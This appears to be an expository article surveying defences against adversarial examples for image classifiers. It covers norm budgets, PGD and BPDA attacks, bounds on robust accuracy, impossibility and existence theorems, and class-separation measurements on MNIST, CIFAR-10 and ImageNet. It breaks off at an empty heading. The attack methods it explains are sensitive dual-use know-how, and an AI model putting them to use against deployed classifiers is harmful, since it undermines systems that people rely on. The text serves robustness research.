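# Using the structure of image datasets to defend against adversarial examples

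## Adversarial examples and the idea of using the data's structure

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. With images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual example of a network that labels a picture of a panda correctly, then mislabels a second picture that looks identical. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the small change that most increased a network's error, and found that the same change could also fool a second network trained on different images, so the fault was not an accident of one training run.

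The best-known defenses change how the model is trained. Others use the structure of the image data. Pixel values, or whole classes of images, may fall into groups separated by wide gaps. If a gap is too wide for the attacker to cross, a classifier could safely place its boundary inside it.

### How much the attacker may change

An attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a picture of a bus, so robustness can only be claimed against changes of limited size. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm (a rule for measuring the size of a change as a single number). The two norms that matter here are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line length of the whole change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value.

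Suppose an attacker changes each pixel of a four-pixel grey image by 8, from brightness values of 100, 150, 200 and 50 to 108, 142, 208 and 42, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ distance is 8/255, about 0.031, and the ℓ2 distance is √(4 × (8/255)²) = 16/255, about 0.063. If the attacker instead changes one pixel by 16 and leaves the other three alone, the ℓ2 distance is still 16/255, but the ℓ∞ distance doubles. An ℓ∞ limit therefore allows small changes to every pixel, while an ℓ2 limit also allows a larger change concentrated in one pixel. When every value changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 distance grows with the size of the image but the ℓ∞ distance does not. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74.

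Researchers choose budgets small enough that the true label should survive any allowed change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, with no trace of its label. Real attackers need not stay within a small budget, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that norm limits match real threats poorly. They still defend these limits because the limits are precise enough to test and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under looser ones.

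### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model, its weights and any processing applied to the image before classification. Carlini and colleagues treat this as the proper assumption, following the principle from cryptography that a designer may keep a small, replaceable secret such as a key but should expect the enemy to know the design. A defence that survives white-box attacks also survives attackers who know less, but a defence that survives those attackers may still fail against a white-box attack.

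An attacker who knows the defence gains little from that knowledge by running a standard attack. An adaptive attack is a white-box attack designed for the particular defence being tested. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them, although the designers of each had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on every defence. A designer's failure to break their own defence is therefore rather weak evidence that it works.

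Most white-box attacks on images follow gradients. A model's loss grows as its prediction gets worse, and the gradient of the loss shows which way to change each pixel value slightly to raise the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the budget. It moves every pixel value one small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has gone past the budget, and repeats. It is called descent because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

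PGD fails when the gradient is useless, and a defence can make it useless without making the model any safer. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest of a few values before classification. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But a larger change, still within the budget, may change the rounded value and flip the prediction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, devised backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such cases. The attacker runs the image through the real defence to get the prediction, but replaces the non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step returns roughly the image it received, the approximation can be the identity function. The resulting gradient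 is slightly wrong and the attack may need more steps, but it usually succeeds. Of nine defences at ICLR 2018 whose designers claimed white-box robustness, seven seemed robust because they obfuscated the gradient. With BPDA and two related techniques, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

An attack that is allowed to change an image by any amount should succeed on every image. If it doesn't, the attack is at fault and the measured robustness is unreliable. The same is true if a defence does worse against attackers who cannot see the model than against those who can.

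### Measuring robustness from above and below

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly when nobody attacks. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change within the budget. The budget also allows leaving an image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Nobody can try every change to an image, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no efficient method is known. Researchers instead compute upper and lower bounds. An image is not robust if an attack finds a harmful change to it, but a better attack might succeed where one fails, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The lower bound is the share of images that have both a correct prediction and a certificate, which is a proof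 that no change within the budget can alter the prediction. Images without a certificate may also be robust, because the method of proof may be too weak to show it.

Suppose a model labels 600 of 1,000 test images correctly under the best available attack, and certificates cover 450 correct predictions. Robust accuracy is then between 45% and 60%. A new attack could lower the upper bound, but not the lower bound.

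RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues maintain, reports only upper bounds on robust accuracy. It runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on every model. It excludes classifiers whose gradients are zero, such as those that round their inputs, because BPDA, which can attack them, has to be adapted to each defence and is hard to standardize. Many defences based on the structure of pixels round their inputs, so they have no common benchmark, and the evidence on them depends on the quality of the attack built to test each one.

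### Three datasets

Most of the evidence comes from three collections of images.

| Dataset | Content | Training images | Usual input | Classes | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 60,000 | 28 × 28 (784 values) | 10 | ℓ∞ 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 50,000 | 32 × 32 (3,072 values) | 10 | ℓ∞ 8/255, or ℓ2 0.5 |
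| ImageNet | Colour photographs of many kinds of object | about 1.28 million | 224 × 224 (150,528 values) | 1,000 | ℓ∞ 4/255 |

The ImageNet row describes the part that classifiers normally use; the full collection has over 14 million images in some twenty thousand categories.

The perturbation allowed on MNIST is almost ten times that allowed on CIFAR-10. It can be that large because most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white, so the ink still contrasts clearly with the background after every pixel moves by 0.3. Photographs lack this margin, so success on MNIST is a poor guide to success on other datasets, especially for defences that depend on how pixel values cluster.

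### The standard defence relies on training

In adversarial training, the trainer attacks the current model at each step, usually with PGD, and then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the attacked images their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues formulated this as choosing weights θ to minimize the average, over images x with labels y, of the maximum loss L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ within the budget. The attack addresses the inner maximization, and the weight updates address the outer minimization.

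In 2017 their networks kept 89.3% accuracy on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 under their strongest white-box attacks, at the budgets in the table. Accuracy under attack has since risen considerably. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 models from RobustBench, the newest from 2024. The most robust reached 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. This robustness came with lower accuracy on clean images, 93.6% and 78.8%, compared with 99.5% and 91.0% for the best ordinary classifiers.

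The benefit of this training is also narrow. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images made to set it against another classifier, which is no better than chance. The majority choice of other people matched an individual's choice at least 85% of the time. Evidently, a classifier can be stable under small changes to natural images without placing the boundaries between classes where people would.

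### An image with one pixel

The alternative is to examine the data before training. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, reviewed 77 papers on the subject and found that robustness depends on how far apart the classes lie, how densely each class fills its region, how many values describe an input and how many samples there are. Much of the theory they reviewed concerns simple artificial distributions, so applying it to photographs requires separate evidence.

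Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) give a simple example in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*. Every image is one pixel with a value between 0 and 1. Images of class 0 lie near 0.6, and images of class 1 lie near 1. The defence, pixel discretization, replaces each pixel before classification with the nearest of a small set of allowed values, called codewords. With the obvious codewords, 0 and 1, every value above 0.5 becomes 1, so both classes turn into the same image and no classifier can tell them apart.

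If we now choose the codewords from the data, they are 0.6 and 1, and the cutoff between them is 0.8. An image at 0.6 or 1 then stays with its class under any change smaller than 0.2. Rounding removes the attacker's change and keeps the information that separates the classes. All of the gain comes from knowing where the pixels lie, since the classifier itself has not improved.

Real images raise three questions that the toy answers easily.

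*Does a robust classifier exist?* With a budget of 0.1, the attacker can move class 0 anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and class 1 anywhere from 0.9 to 1, so a cut at 0.8 classifies every case correctly. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can move either class to 0.8, and no classifier can be right about both. Whether a robust classifier exists therefore depends on whether the classes lie more than twice the budget apart, which researchers can measure for real datasets. Concentration of measure is another concern in high dimensions. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that holds half the probability. If a classifier's errors fill a large enough set in such a space, a small change to nearly any image can make the classifier get it wrong.

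Even if a robust classifier exists, the available data may not be enough to learn it. A handful of one-pixel images would reveal the two clusters, but 50,000 photographs with 3,072 values each may reveal much less. According to Xiong and colleagues, a model that is both accurate and robust needs more training samples than one that is only accurate, and the number grows with the dimension of the input. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained one network design on different mixtures of original CIFAR-10 images and images from a generative model. Accuracy under a PGD attack at 8/255 was 56.85% with the original training set alone and 73.77% with nine generated images for every original. The test images and the attack budget were the same, so a robust classifier at least as good as the better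 one existed all along, but the original images were not enough to find it.

Whether the defence holds against an attacker who knows it depends on how close the pixels are to the cut. In the toy, with a budget of 0.1 and every pixel exactly at 0.6 or 1, knowing the codewords doesn't help the attacker, because no allowed change reaches the cut. This argument is already a certificate. But if a pixel is at 0.79, the attacker can add 0.02 to push it past the cut at 0.8, and its rounded value jumps from 0.6 to 1. The base model, meaning the classifier that receives the preprocessed image, then sees a change of 0.4, twenty times the change the attacker made. Rounding erases small changes in the middle of a cluster but magnifies them at its edge, which an attacker can locate from the codewords.

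## Theorems on which data distributions allow a robust classifier

For one-pixel images, a robust classifier exists if the classes lie more than twice the budget apart. Real images have thousands of pixels, and in 2018 several groups proved that for some families of high-dimensional data, every classifier, or every classifier that makes any errors, is vulnerable to small changes. Later theorems describe data to which these proofs do not apply.

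The impossibility proofs depend on how much a set grows when one adds every point within a short distance of it. On a circle of radius 1, extending a half circle by 0.1 at both ends raises its share of the circumference from 50% to 53%. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, extending a half sphere by 0.1 raises its share of the surface from 50% to at least 94.8%. Any other set that covers half the sphere grows at least as much. Such a statement is called an isoperimetric inequality, and it is one way to prove concentration of measure.

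### Rare errors that lie close to everything

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied artificial data with two classes, which lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points along the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

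They prove that if a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. In 500 dimensions, 99% accuracy gives a distance of about 0.10. Cutting the error rate ten thousandfold, to one in a million, only doubles the distance to about 0.21. Errors are farthest from other points on average when they form a cap around one pole. But in 500 dimensions, even a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches nearly to the equator, and most points lie near the equator.

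This limit applies only to classifiers that make errors. A classifier that separates the spheres at radius 1.15 makes none, and no change shorter than 0.15 can move a point on either sphere across its boundary. Gilmer and colleagues found that a simple network learned a perfect boundary when they gave it unlimited data. When they trained the same network on a million points, it again made no errors in 20 million tests, but its boundary was wrong along more than half of its axes. A robust classifier for the spheres therefore exists, and the difficulty is in learning it.

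The structure of the data can also help in learning a robust classifier. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses the fact that two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. Linking every pair closer than a threshold just above 1.41 joins the inner points into one cluster and leaves the outer points isolated, which is enough to build a robust classifier.

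### The same argument in any concentrated space

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument beyond spheres. It describes a space by its concentration function α(b), which is the largest amount of probability that can lie farther than b from a set holding at least half the probability. A space is concentrated if α(b) is tiny for a small b.

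The proof applies the definition of α twice. Suppose a classifier's error region holds more probability than α(b₁), and let S be the set of points farther than b₁ from every error. If S held at least half the probability, then all but at most α(b₁) of the probability would lie within b₁ of S. The error region is too large to fit in the remainder, so some error would lie within b₁ of S, which contradicts the definition of S. More than half the probability must therefore lie within b₁ of an error. Applying the definition of α to that set shows that all but at most α(b₂) of the probability lies within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

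Suppose the n pixels of an input are independent and an attacker may change up to b of them by any amount. If a set of inputs has probability p, a random input is within b pixel changes of that set with probability at least 1 − exp(−b²/n)/p. With 784 pixels, as in an MNIST image, and a classifier that is wrong on 1% of inputs, changing 85 pixels (11% of the image) is enough to cause an error on 99% of inputs. With 150,528 values, as in an ImageNet input, 1,178 changes (0.8% of the values) are enough.

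Neighbouring pixels in real images are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether real images form a concentrated space. Gilmer and colleagues found reason to doubt that MNIST images do. They constructed an error region that contained 1% of the images and lay at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the rest, whereas the errors of an ordinary network with 0.7% test error lay only 1.3 away on average. The geometry of the data therefore did not prevent that network from being much more robust. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that the sphere argument alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

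The theorems on spheres and concentrated spaces also share a definition under which an attack succeeds only if the classifier gets the true label of the changed image wrong, so a perfect classifier is safe by definition. In the next two results, any change of the predicted label counts as a success, so they also cover perfect classifiers. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that the definitions nearly agree when the classifier is accurate and small changes preserve the true label. They differ when the true classes touch, because a small change can then turn an image into a real member of another class.

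### Images from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth generative model produces the images. The model turns a latent vector of d independent normal random numbers into an image. In the simplest case, the model has a Lipschitz constant L, so moving the latent vector by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt.

In this setting the latent vectors are spread out, even if the images are not. The isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions shows that most latent vectors lie near a class boundary, and smoothness implies the same for the images. If no class has more than half the probability, then for at least a fraction 1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²)) of images, some change of length η can alter the label. For η = 2L the bound is 83%.

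Whether 2L is a small change depends on d. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their average length matches that of the latent vectors, which is close to √d. If L = 1, a change of length 2 is a fifth of the length of a typical image when d = 100 and a fiftieth when d = 10,000.

Using a generator with 100 latent numbers and an estimate of its smoothness, they calculated that any CIFAR-10 classifier can be fooled on a quarter of images by changes no longer than a tenth of the image's length. A uniform mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 27.7, so a tenth is about 2.8. That is more than five times the largest change usually allowed, 0.5, so the result does not rule out a classifier that is robust to changes of that size. The adversarially trained network they tested was far less robust than the theorem allows, since changes of about 0.2% of the image's length fooled it on a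 quarter of images.

The theorem does not rule out a robust classifier when the generator has few latent dimensions or is discontinuous, for instance because it uses a separate function for each class. Fawzi and colleagues infer that if human vision withstands small changes to images, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many latent dimensions.

They also show how a classifier could use the generator. Suppose all generated images within distance r of a given generated image share its label. If an attacker changes that image by less than r/2, the generated image nearest to the result is less than r from the original, by the triangle inequality, and so has the same label. A classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest generated image therefore withstands every change smaller than r/2, including changes that result in an image the generator can't produce.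 The proof assumes that the classifier can find the nearest generated image, which may be hard.

### A bound for images in the pixel cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the generator and worked with pixel values directly. An image with n values between 0 and 1 is a point in a cube with n dimensions and sides of length 1. A classifier divides this cube into regions, one for each label. Choose a class whose region fills no more than half the cube, and pick a random image from that class. With probability P, either the classifier already gets the image wrong or a change of ℓ2 length at most ε alters its label, where

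P ≥ 1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

U is the highest value of the class's probability density. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and one spread evenly over a tenth of the volume has U = 10. Shafahi and colleagues printed the exponent as −2πε², but their proof gives −πε², as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out.

The regions with other labels together fill at least half the cube. By an isoperimetric inequality for the cube, enlarging these regions by ε covers everything except a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). Every safe image of the class lies in this remainder. Since the density never exceeds U, the probability of drawing an image from the remainder is at most U times its volume.

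Suppose two classes are each spread uniformly over half of a 3,072-dimensional cube, so that U = 2. At ε = 1, at least 98.6% of images are vulnerable, even though ε is small compared with the cube's diagonal of √3072, or about 55. This holds for any split of the cube into halves.

The bound is useful only if U is small. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 in ℓ2, the subtracted term is 0.145 × U, so the bound drops to zero once U reaches 7. The ℓ∞ version has the same formula, and at 8/255 the subtracted term is about 5 even if U = 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for any class. Shafahi and colleagues argue that a better proof would not change this much, because some sets in the cube grow that slowly under ℓ∞ changes. They also give a sharper bound for classes that the classifier assigns only a small part of the cube. With 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, at least one class must get such a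 small part, but U still has to be modest.

### How a compact class escapes the bound

Now suppose a class is spread evenly over a small cube with sides of 0.1, again in 3,072 dimensions. Its volume is 0.1³⁰⁷² = 10⁻³⁰⁷², so U = 10³⁰⁷². For the bound to rise above zero, exp(−πε²)/(2πε) has to fall below 10⁻³⁰⁷², which happens only when ε exceeds about 47, while the diagonal of the whole space is about 55. The theorem is still true for this class, but it gives no information about small changes.

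In general, if a class fits in a volume of e^(−λn), the bound is vacuous until ε is roughly √(λn/π). This threshold grows in proportion to the cube's diagonal, so adding dimensions does not make the bound informative at a smaller fraction of the diagonal.

A class can be vulnerable even when the bound is empty. If the pixel values of one class all lie between 0.2 and 0.3, and those of another between 0.7 and 0.8, a classifier that compares the average brightness with 0.5 withstands any ℓ∞ change below 0.2 and any ℓ2 change shorter than 11. Moving the two small cubes that contain these classes together until they share a face leaves U unchanged but puts every image within 0.1 of that face. With a budget of 0.1, images from both classes can then reach the same points on the face, so no classifier can protect both.

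Shafahi and colleagues anticipated the objection that real images may lie on thin, low-dimensional surfaces, where U is infinite. They propose adding a little random noise to every pixel and applying the theorem to the noisy images. The noise gives the surface some thickness, which makes U finite. This works in principle, but noise of up to 0.05 in either direction turns each image into a small cube with sides of 0.1. U can then be as high as 10³⁰⁷², and the bound may be as uninformative as in the example. The fix helps only if the class is varied enough that its noisy images fill a large part of the space.

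They also proved that having more pixels does not alone make robustness harder to achieve. Replacing every pixel of an MNIST image with a b × b block of identical pixels increases the ℓ2 change needed to defeat all classifiers by exactly a factor of b, and the image's ℓ2 norm grows by the same factor. A classifier for the large images can average each block and pass the result to a classifier for the small ones.

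### Robustness requires localized classes

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist only if the data distribution is concentrated, meaning that nearly all of its probability lies in a tiny volume. Mahloujifar and colleagues use the same word to mean that nearly every point is close to any large set, which makes robustness harder. The uniform distribution over a high-dimensional cube is concentrated in their sense but not at all in the sense of Pal and colleagues. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore use the term "localized" for distributions that Pal and colleagues call concentrated.

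A distribution over n dimensions is localized, with parameters C, ε and δ, if some set holds at least 1 − δ of its probability and has volume at most C·e^(−nε). The theorem assumes that the images lie in a ball of radius 1, away from its edge, and that the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of ε. If some classifier has robust error (1 minus its robust accuracy) of at most δ, then at least one class is localized with the same ε and δ, and C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. If all K classes are equally common, every class is localized, with Kδ in place of δ.

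The proof starts with a class whose robust error is at most δ, which must exist if the average robust error is at most δ. Let A be the region that the classifier assigns to this class, and let the core be the points of A that lie at least ε from its boundary. An image from this class is classified robustly only if it lies in the core, so the core contains at least 1 − δ of the class. The union of the balls of radius ε around the core's points still lies inside A.

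The nth root of the volume of such a sum of two sets is at least the nth root of one set's volume plus the nth root of the other's, by the Brunn–Minkowski inequality. Since A fits in a ball of radius 1, the nth root of the small ball's volume is at least ε times the nth root of A's volume. The nth root of the core's volume is therefore at most 1 − ε times the nth root of A's. So the core has at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of A's volume, which is less than e^(−nε) of it.

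For CIFAR-10, a ball that contains the whole pixel cube has a radius of 27.7. Rescaling that radius to 1 turns the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 into about 0.018, and the core can then fill at most about 10⁻²⁴ of its region. Shortening every side of a 3,072-dimensional cube by 1.8% also leaves only about 10⁻²⁴ of its volume. In high dimensions, a set can have an exponentially small volume and still be almost as wide as the whole space, so localization is a milder requirement than the 10⁻²⁴ bound makes it seem.

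Pal and colleagues infer that natural images must be localized, because people recognize them robustly. This inference depends on the premise about human vision, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues have since found direct evidence of localization in three image collections. The theorem's conclusion is also weaker when the classes are very unequal in size. If 95% of the images show dogs and 5% show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" has a robust error of only 5%. Its region for dogs is the entire space, so C is large and the theorem implies little about how the dog images are arranged.

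### Separation makes a robust classifier possible

Localization does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists. If every class occupied the same tiny set, even an accurate classifier would be impossible. A classifier can separate the two small cubes that share a face, but not robustly.

Pal and colleagues therefore define a strongly localized distribution, which adds a condition on overlap. Each class k must have a set Sₖ that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability. The sets of all the other classes, each enlarged by 2ε, may together hold at most γ of the probability of class k. If every class meets both conditions, a classifier exists with a robust error of at most δ + γ at budget ε.

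The proof constructs the classifier by assigning label k to every point within ε of Sₖ, except points that are also within ε of another class's set. If an image in Sₖ is more than 2ε from all the other sets, then after any change of length at most ε it is still within ε of Sₖ and more than ε from the others, so the classifier still assigns it label k. This argument doesn't cover images outside Sₖ, which make up at most δ of the class, or images within 2ε of another set, which make up at most γ. The factor of two arises as in the one-pixel example, because each class needs its own margin of ε.

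This proof relies on the separation between classes, not on their volume. Wherever the resulting classifier is robust, small volumes follow from the earlier theorem. Pal and colleagues illustrate γ with two thin sheets, one for each class, that cross at a right angle in a cube with sides of length 2. Each class is spread evenly over its sheet. With a budget of 0.05 and very thin sheets, about 10% of each class lies within 0.1 of the other sheet. The constructed classifier may not be robust on those images, but it is robust on the rest.

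Pal and colleagues' example on the sphere more directly answers Shafahi and colleagues, who had also proved a bound for the sphere, again with the peak density of the class as a factor. Pal and colleagues choose a point on the sphere as a pole and place class 1 within a distance of 0.1 of it, measured along the surface. They make the density rise steeply towards the pole, so that the distance of a random class 1 image from the pole is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.1. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 has no upper limit, so the impossibility bound rules nothing out, and a flat cut through the sphere at distance 0.1 from the pole separates the classes perfectly.

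This classifier is less robust than the example may suggest. At a budget of 0.05, half of class 1 can cross the cut, and at 0.1 all of it can. Class 2 is hardly affected, because in high dimensions nearly all of its images lie close to the equator. Pal and colleagues obtain a more robust version by gathering class 2 around the opposite pole. Another way is to keep the data unchanged and move the cut into the nearly empty space between the pole and the equator. In 100 dimensions, with the cut at a distance of 0.8 from the pole, a budget of 0.4 lets no image of class 1 and fewer than one in a thousand of class 2 cross. This wide margin requires only a tiny δ, to leave out the few class 2 images near the pole.

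### A classifier that exists may still be hard to find

The proof's construction assumes that the sets Sₖ are known. Nobody has a description of the set of all cat photographs, and the theorem gives no general method for finding such a description from examples. But Pal and colleagues build a working classifier for the special case of classes that lie near flat, low-dimensional subspaces.

Their theorems also do not conflict with results on computational hardness, which concern how much computation it takes to find a robust classifier. Data and computation can be separate obstacles. Mahloujifar and colleagues cite a proof by Bubeck and colleagues that, if a robust classifier exists, a small number of training examples contains enough information to identify one. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) reports that Bubeck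 and colleagues also described settings in which robust training takes more computation than ordinary training.

Strong localization is also hard to check. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider checking it generally intractable for real images, because it is a property of the whole distribution and not just a sample. Distances between images in an existing dataset are much easier to measure, and a separate theorem shows that a robust classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart.

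## Measurements of how far apart the classes lie in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

A dataset is r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, which leaves a margin of r for each class. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this margin in four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For every training and test image, they found the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label. Their search was exact, so it can't have missed a closer pair. In CIFAR-10, the training images alone form more than a billion pairs with different labels.

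Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, the measurements covered SVHN, which has 73,257 training photographs of digits from house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts about 258,000 ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images (2r) | r | Budget ε | r/ε | Smallest distance from test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.812 |
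| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 | 3.4 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 1.5 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 | 18 | 0.224 |

In all four collections, r is larger than the budget ε that Yang and colleagues used, but their budgets for MNIST and ImageNet are unusually small. At the more common MNIST budget of 0.3, r is only 1.2 times ε, and at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, it is 5.7 times ε. Pixel values are multiples of 1/255, so the CIFAR-10 distance is exactly 54/255 and r is half that, 27/255, compared with a budget of 8/255. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, found the same distance for the CIFAR-10 training and test sets together.

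The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of images. One SVHN image appeared twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and three photographs in Restricted ImageNet appeared both as a cat and as a dog. With these duplicates, the smallest distance between classes would be zero, and no classifier could be right about both copies. Yang and colleagues also removed a few very noisy images. The exclusions hardly affect the accuracy a classifier could reach, but the minimum distance over a whole dataset can depend on a single bad label.

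### Why separation is enough

Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes are r-separated, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to changes of size r. This classifier gives each image the label of the nearest image that any class could produce, whether or not that nearest image is in the dataset.

Take an image x of class y. Its distance to its own class, d_y(x), is zero, and its distance to any other class is at least 2r. Suppose an attacker changes x into x′, at a distance of at most ε, where ε is less than r. For any image z, the triangle inequality gives

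dist(x′, z) ≤ dist(x, z) + ε and dist(x′, z) ≥ dist(x, z) − ε.

This holds for every image z in class i, so dᵢ also changes by at most ε. Therefore x′ is at most ε from class y, which is less than r, and at least 2r − ε from any other class, which is more than r. Class y is still the nearest, so the classifier labels x′ correctly. If ε equals r, two classes can tie.

Given the distances measured in CIFAR-10, an image changed by 8/255 stays within 8/255 of its own class and at least 46/255 from every other class. The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including ℓ2.

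Like a neural network, this classifier computes a score for each class and chooses the class with the best score. The scores, dᵢ(x)/r, have a Lipschitz constant of 1/r, so changing the input by a distance of r alters each score by at most 1. The right class starts at least 2 ahead of the others. A classifier can therefore be robust with scores that change gradually between classes, as long as the gap between the classes is wide enough.

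The theorem was a reply to Tsipras and colleagues, who had constructed a distribution on which no classifier can be both robust and highly accurate on clean data. They suspected that the two goals conflict in general. In their example, one input value equals the label except when it is occasionally flipped, and the others follow normal distributions whose means differ slightly between the classes. Those distributions overlap, so the classes are not r-separated for any r. Yang and colleagues argue that image datasets are different and that the conflict is not inherent in them.

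### What a sample leaves open

The theorem concerns every image that a class could produce, but the measurements cover only collected images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this difference and argue that images of different classes must rarely come close together, if they ever do, because none did in the test sets.

None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies within 2ε of a training image from another class, which suggests that few new images would. If more than 0.03% of new images did, a test set of this size would include at least one such image at least 95% of the time. But this result covers only distances to the 50,000 training images. It doesn't rule out that a new cat photograph lies close to a possible dog photograph outside the training set.

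*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives an exact result that shows how much measurements on a sample can miss. The result applies to two equally common classes that follow normal distributions with the same spread. If the standard deviation is 1 in every direction and the two centres are 2m apart, the best attack of ℓ2 size at most ε moves each class towards the other by ε. The lowest possible error under attack is then Q(m − ε), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. For m = 3, this error is 0.13% without an attack and 15.9% at ε = 2.

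A sample of 50,000 such points in 3,072 dimensions would match the CIFAR-10 training set in size and dimension. Two points from different classes would typically be about 79 apart, because small differences in thousands of directions add up, and the closest such pair would almost certainly be more than 70 apart. The sample would be r-separated with r = 35, over 17 times the budget, yet every classifier would fail on at least 15.9% of new points under attack. A large minimum distance between classes in a high-dimensional sample is therefore weak evidence that the classes don't overlap. The example doesn't show that CIFAR-10 classes do overlap, because photographs are far more regular than this noise.

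As a control, Yang and colleagues assigned the labels at random and measured the distances again. For CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between training images with different labels fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which is still twice the 0.062 required for a perturbation budget of 0.031. The dataset therefore passes the separation test even with meaningless labels. The average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label barely changed, from 0.479 with the real labels to 0.476 with random ones. Yang and colleagues emphasize that real labels give the larger minimum, but at this budget the test mostly measures how thinly the images are scattered.

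MNIST gives a more meaningful result. With random labels, the smallest distance between images with different labels drops from 0.737 to 0.231. That is just enough for a budget of 0.1 but well short of the 0.6 required for a budget of 0.3. MNIST passes the test at the larger budget because images of different digits differ by more than images of the same digit sometimes do.

The ImageNet evidence comes from Restricted ImageNet, which covers only about a fifth of the photographs, in nine classes instead of 1,000. It puts all its dogs in one class, while the full dataset has separate classes for many breeds. Finer classes make it more likely that similar images have different labels, and even the nine broad classes contained three photographs with conflicting labels.

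### Separated classes need not be clusters

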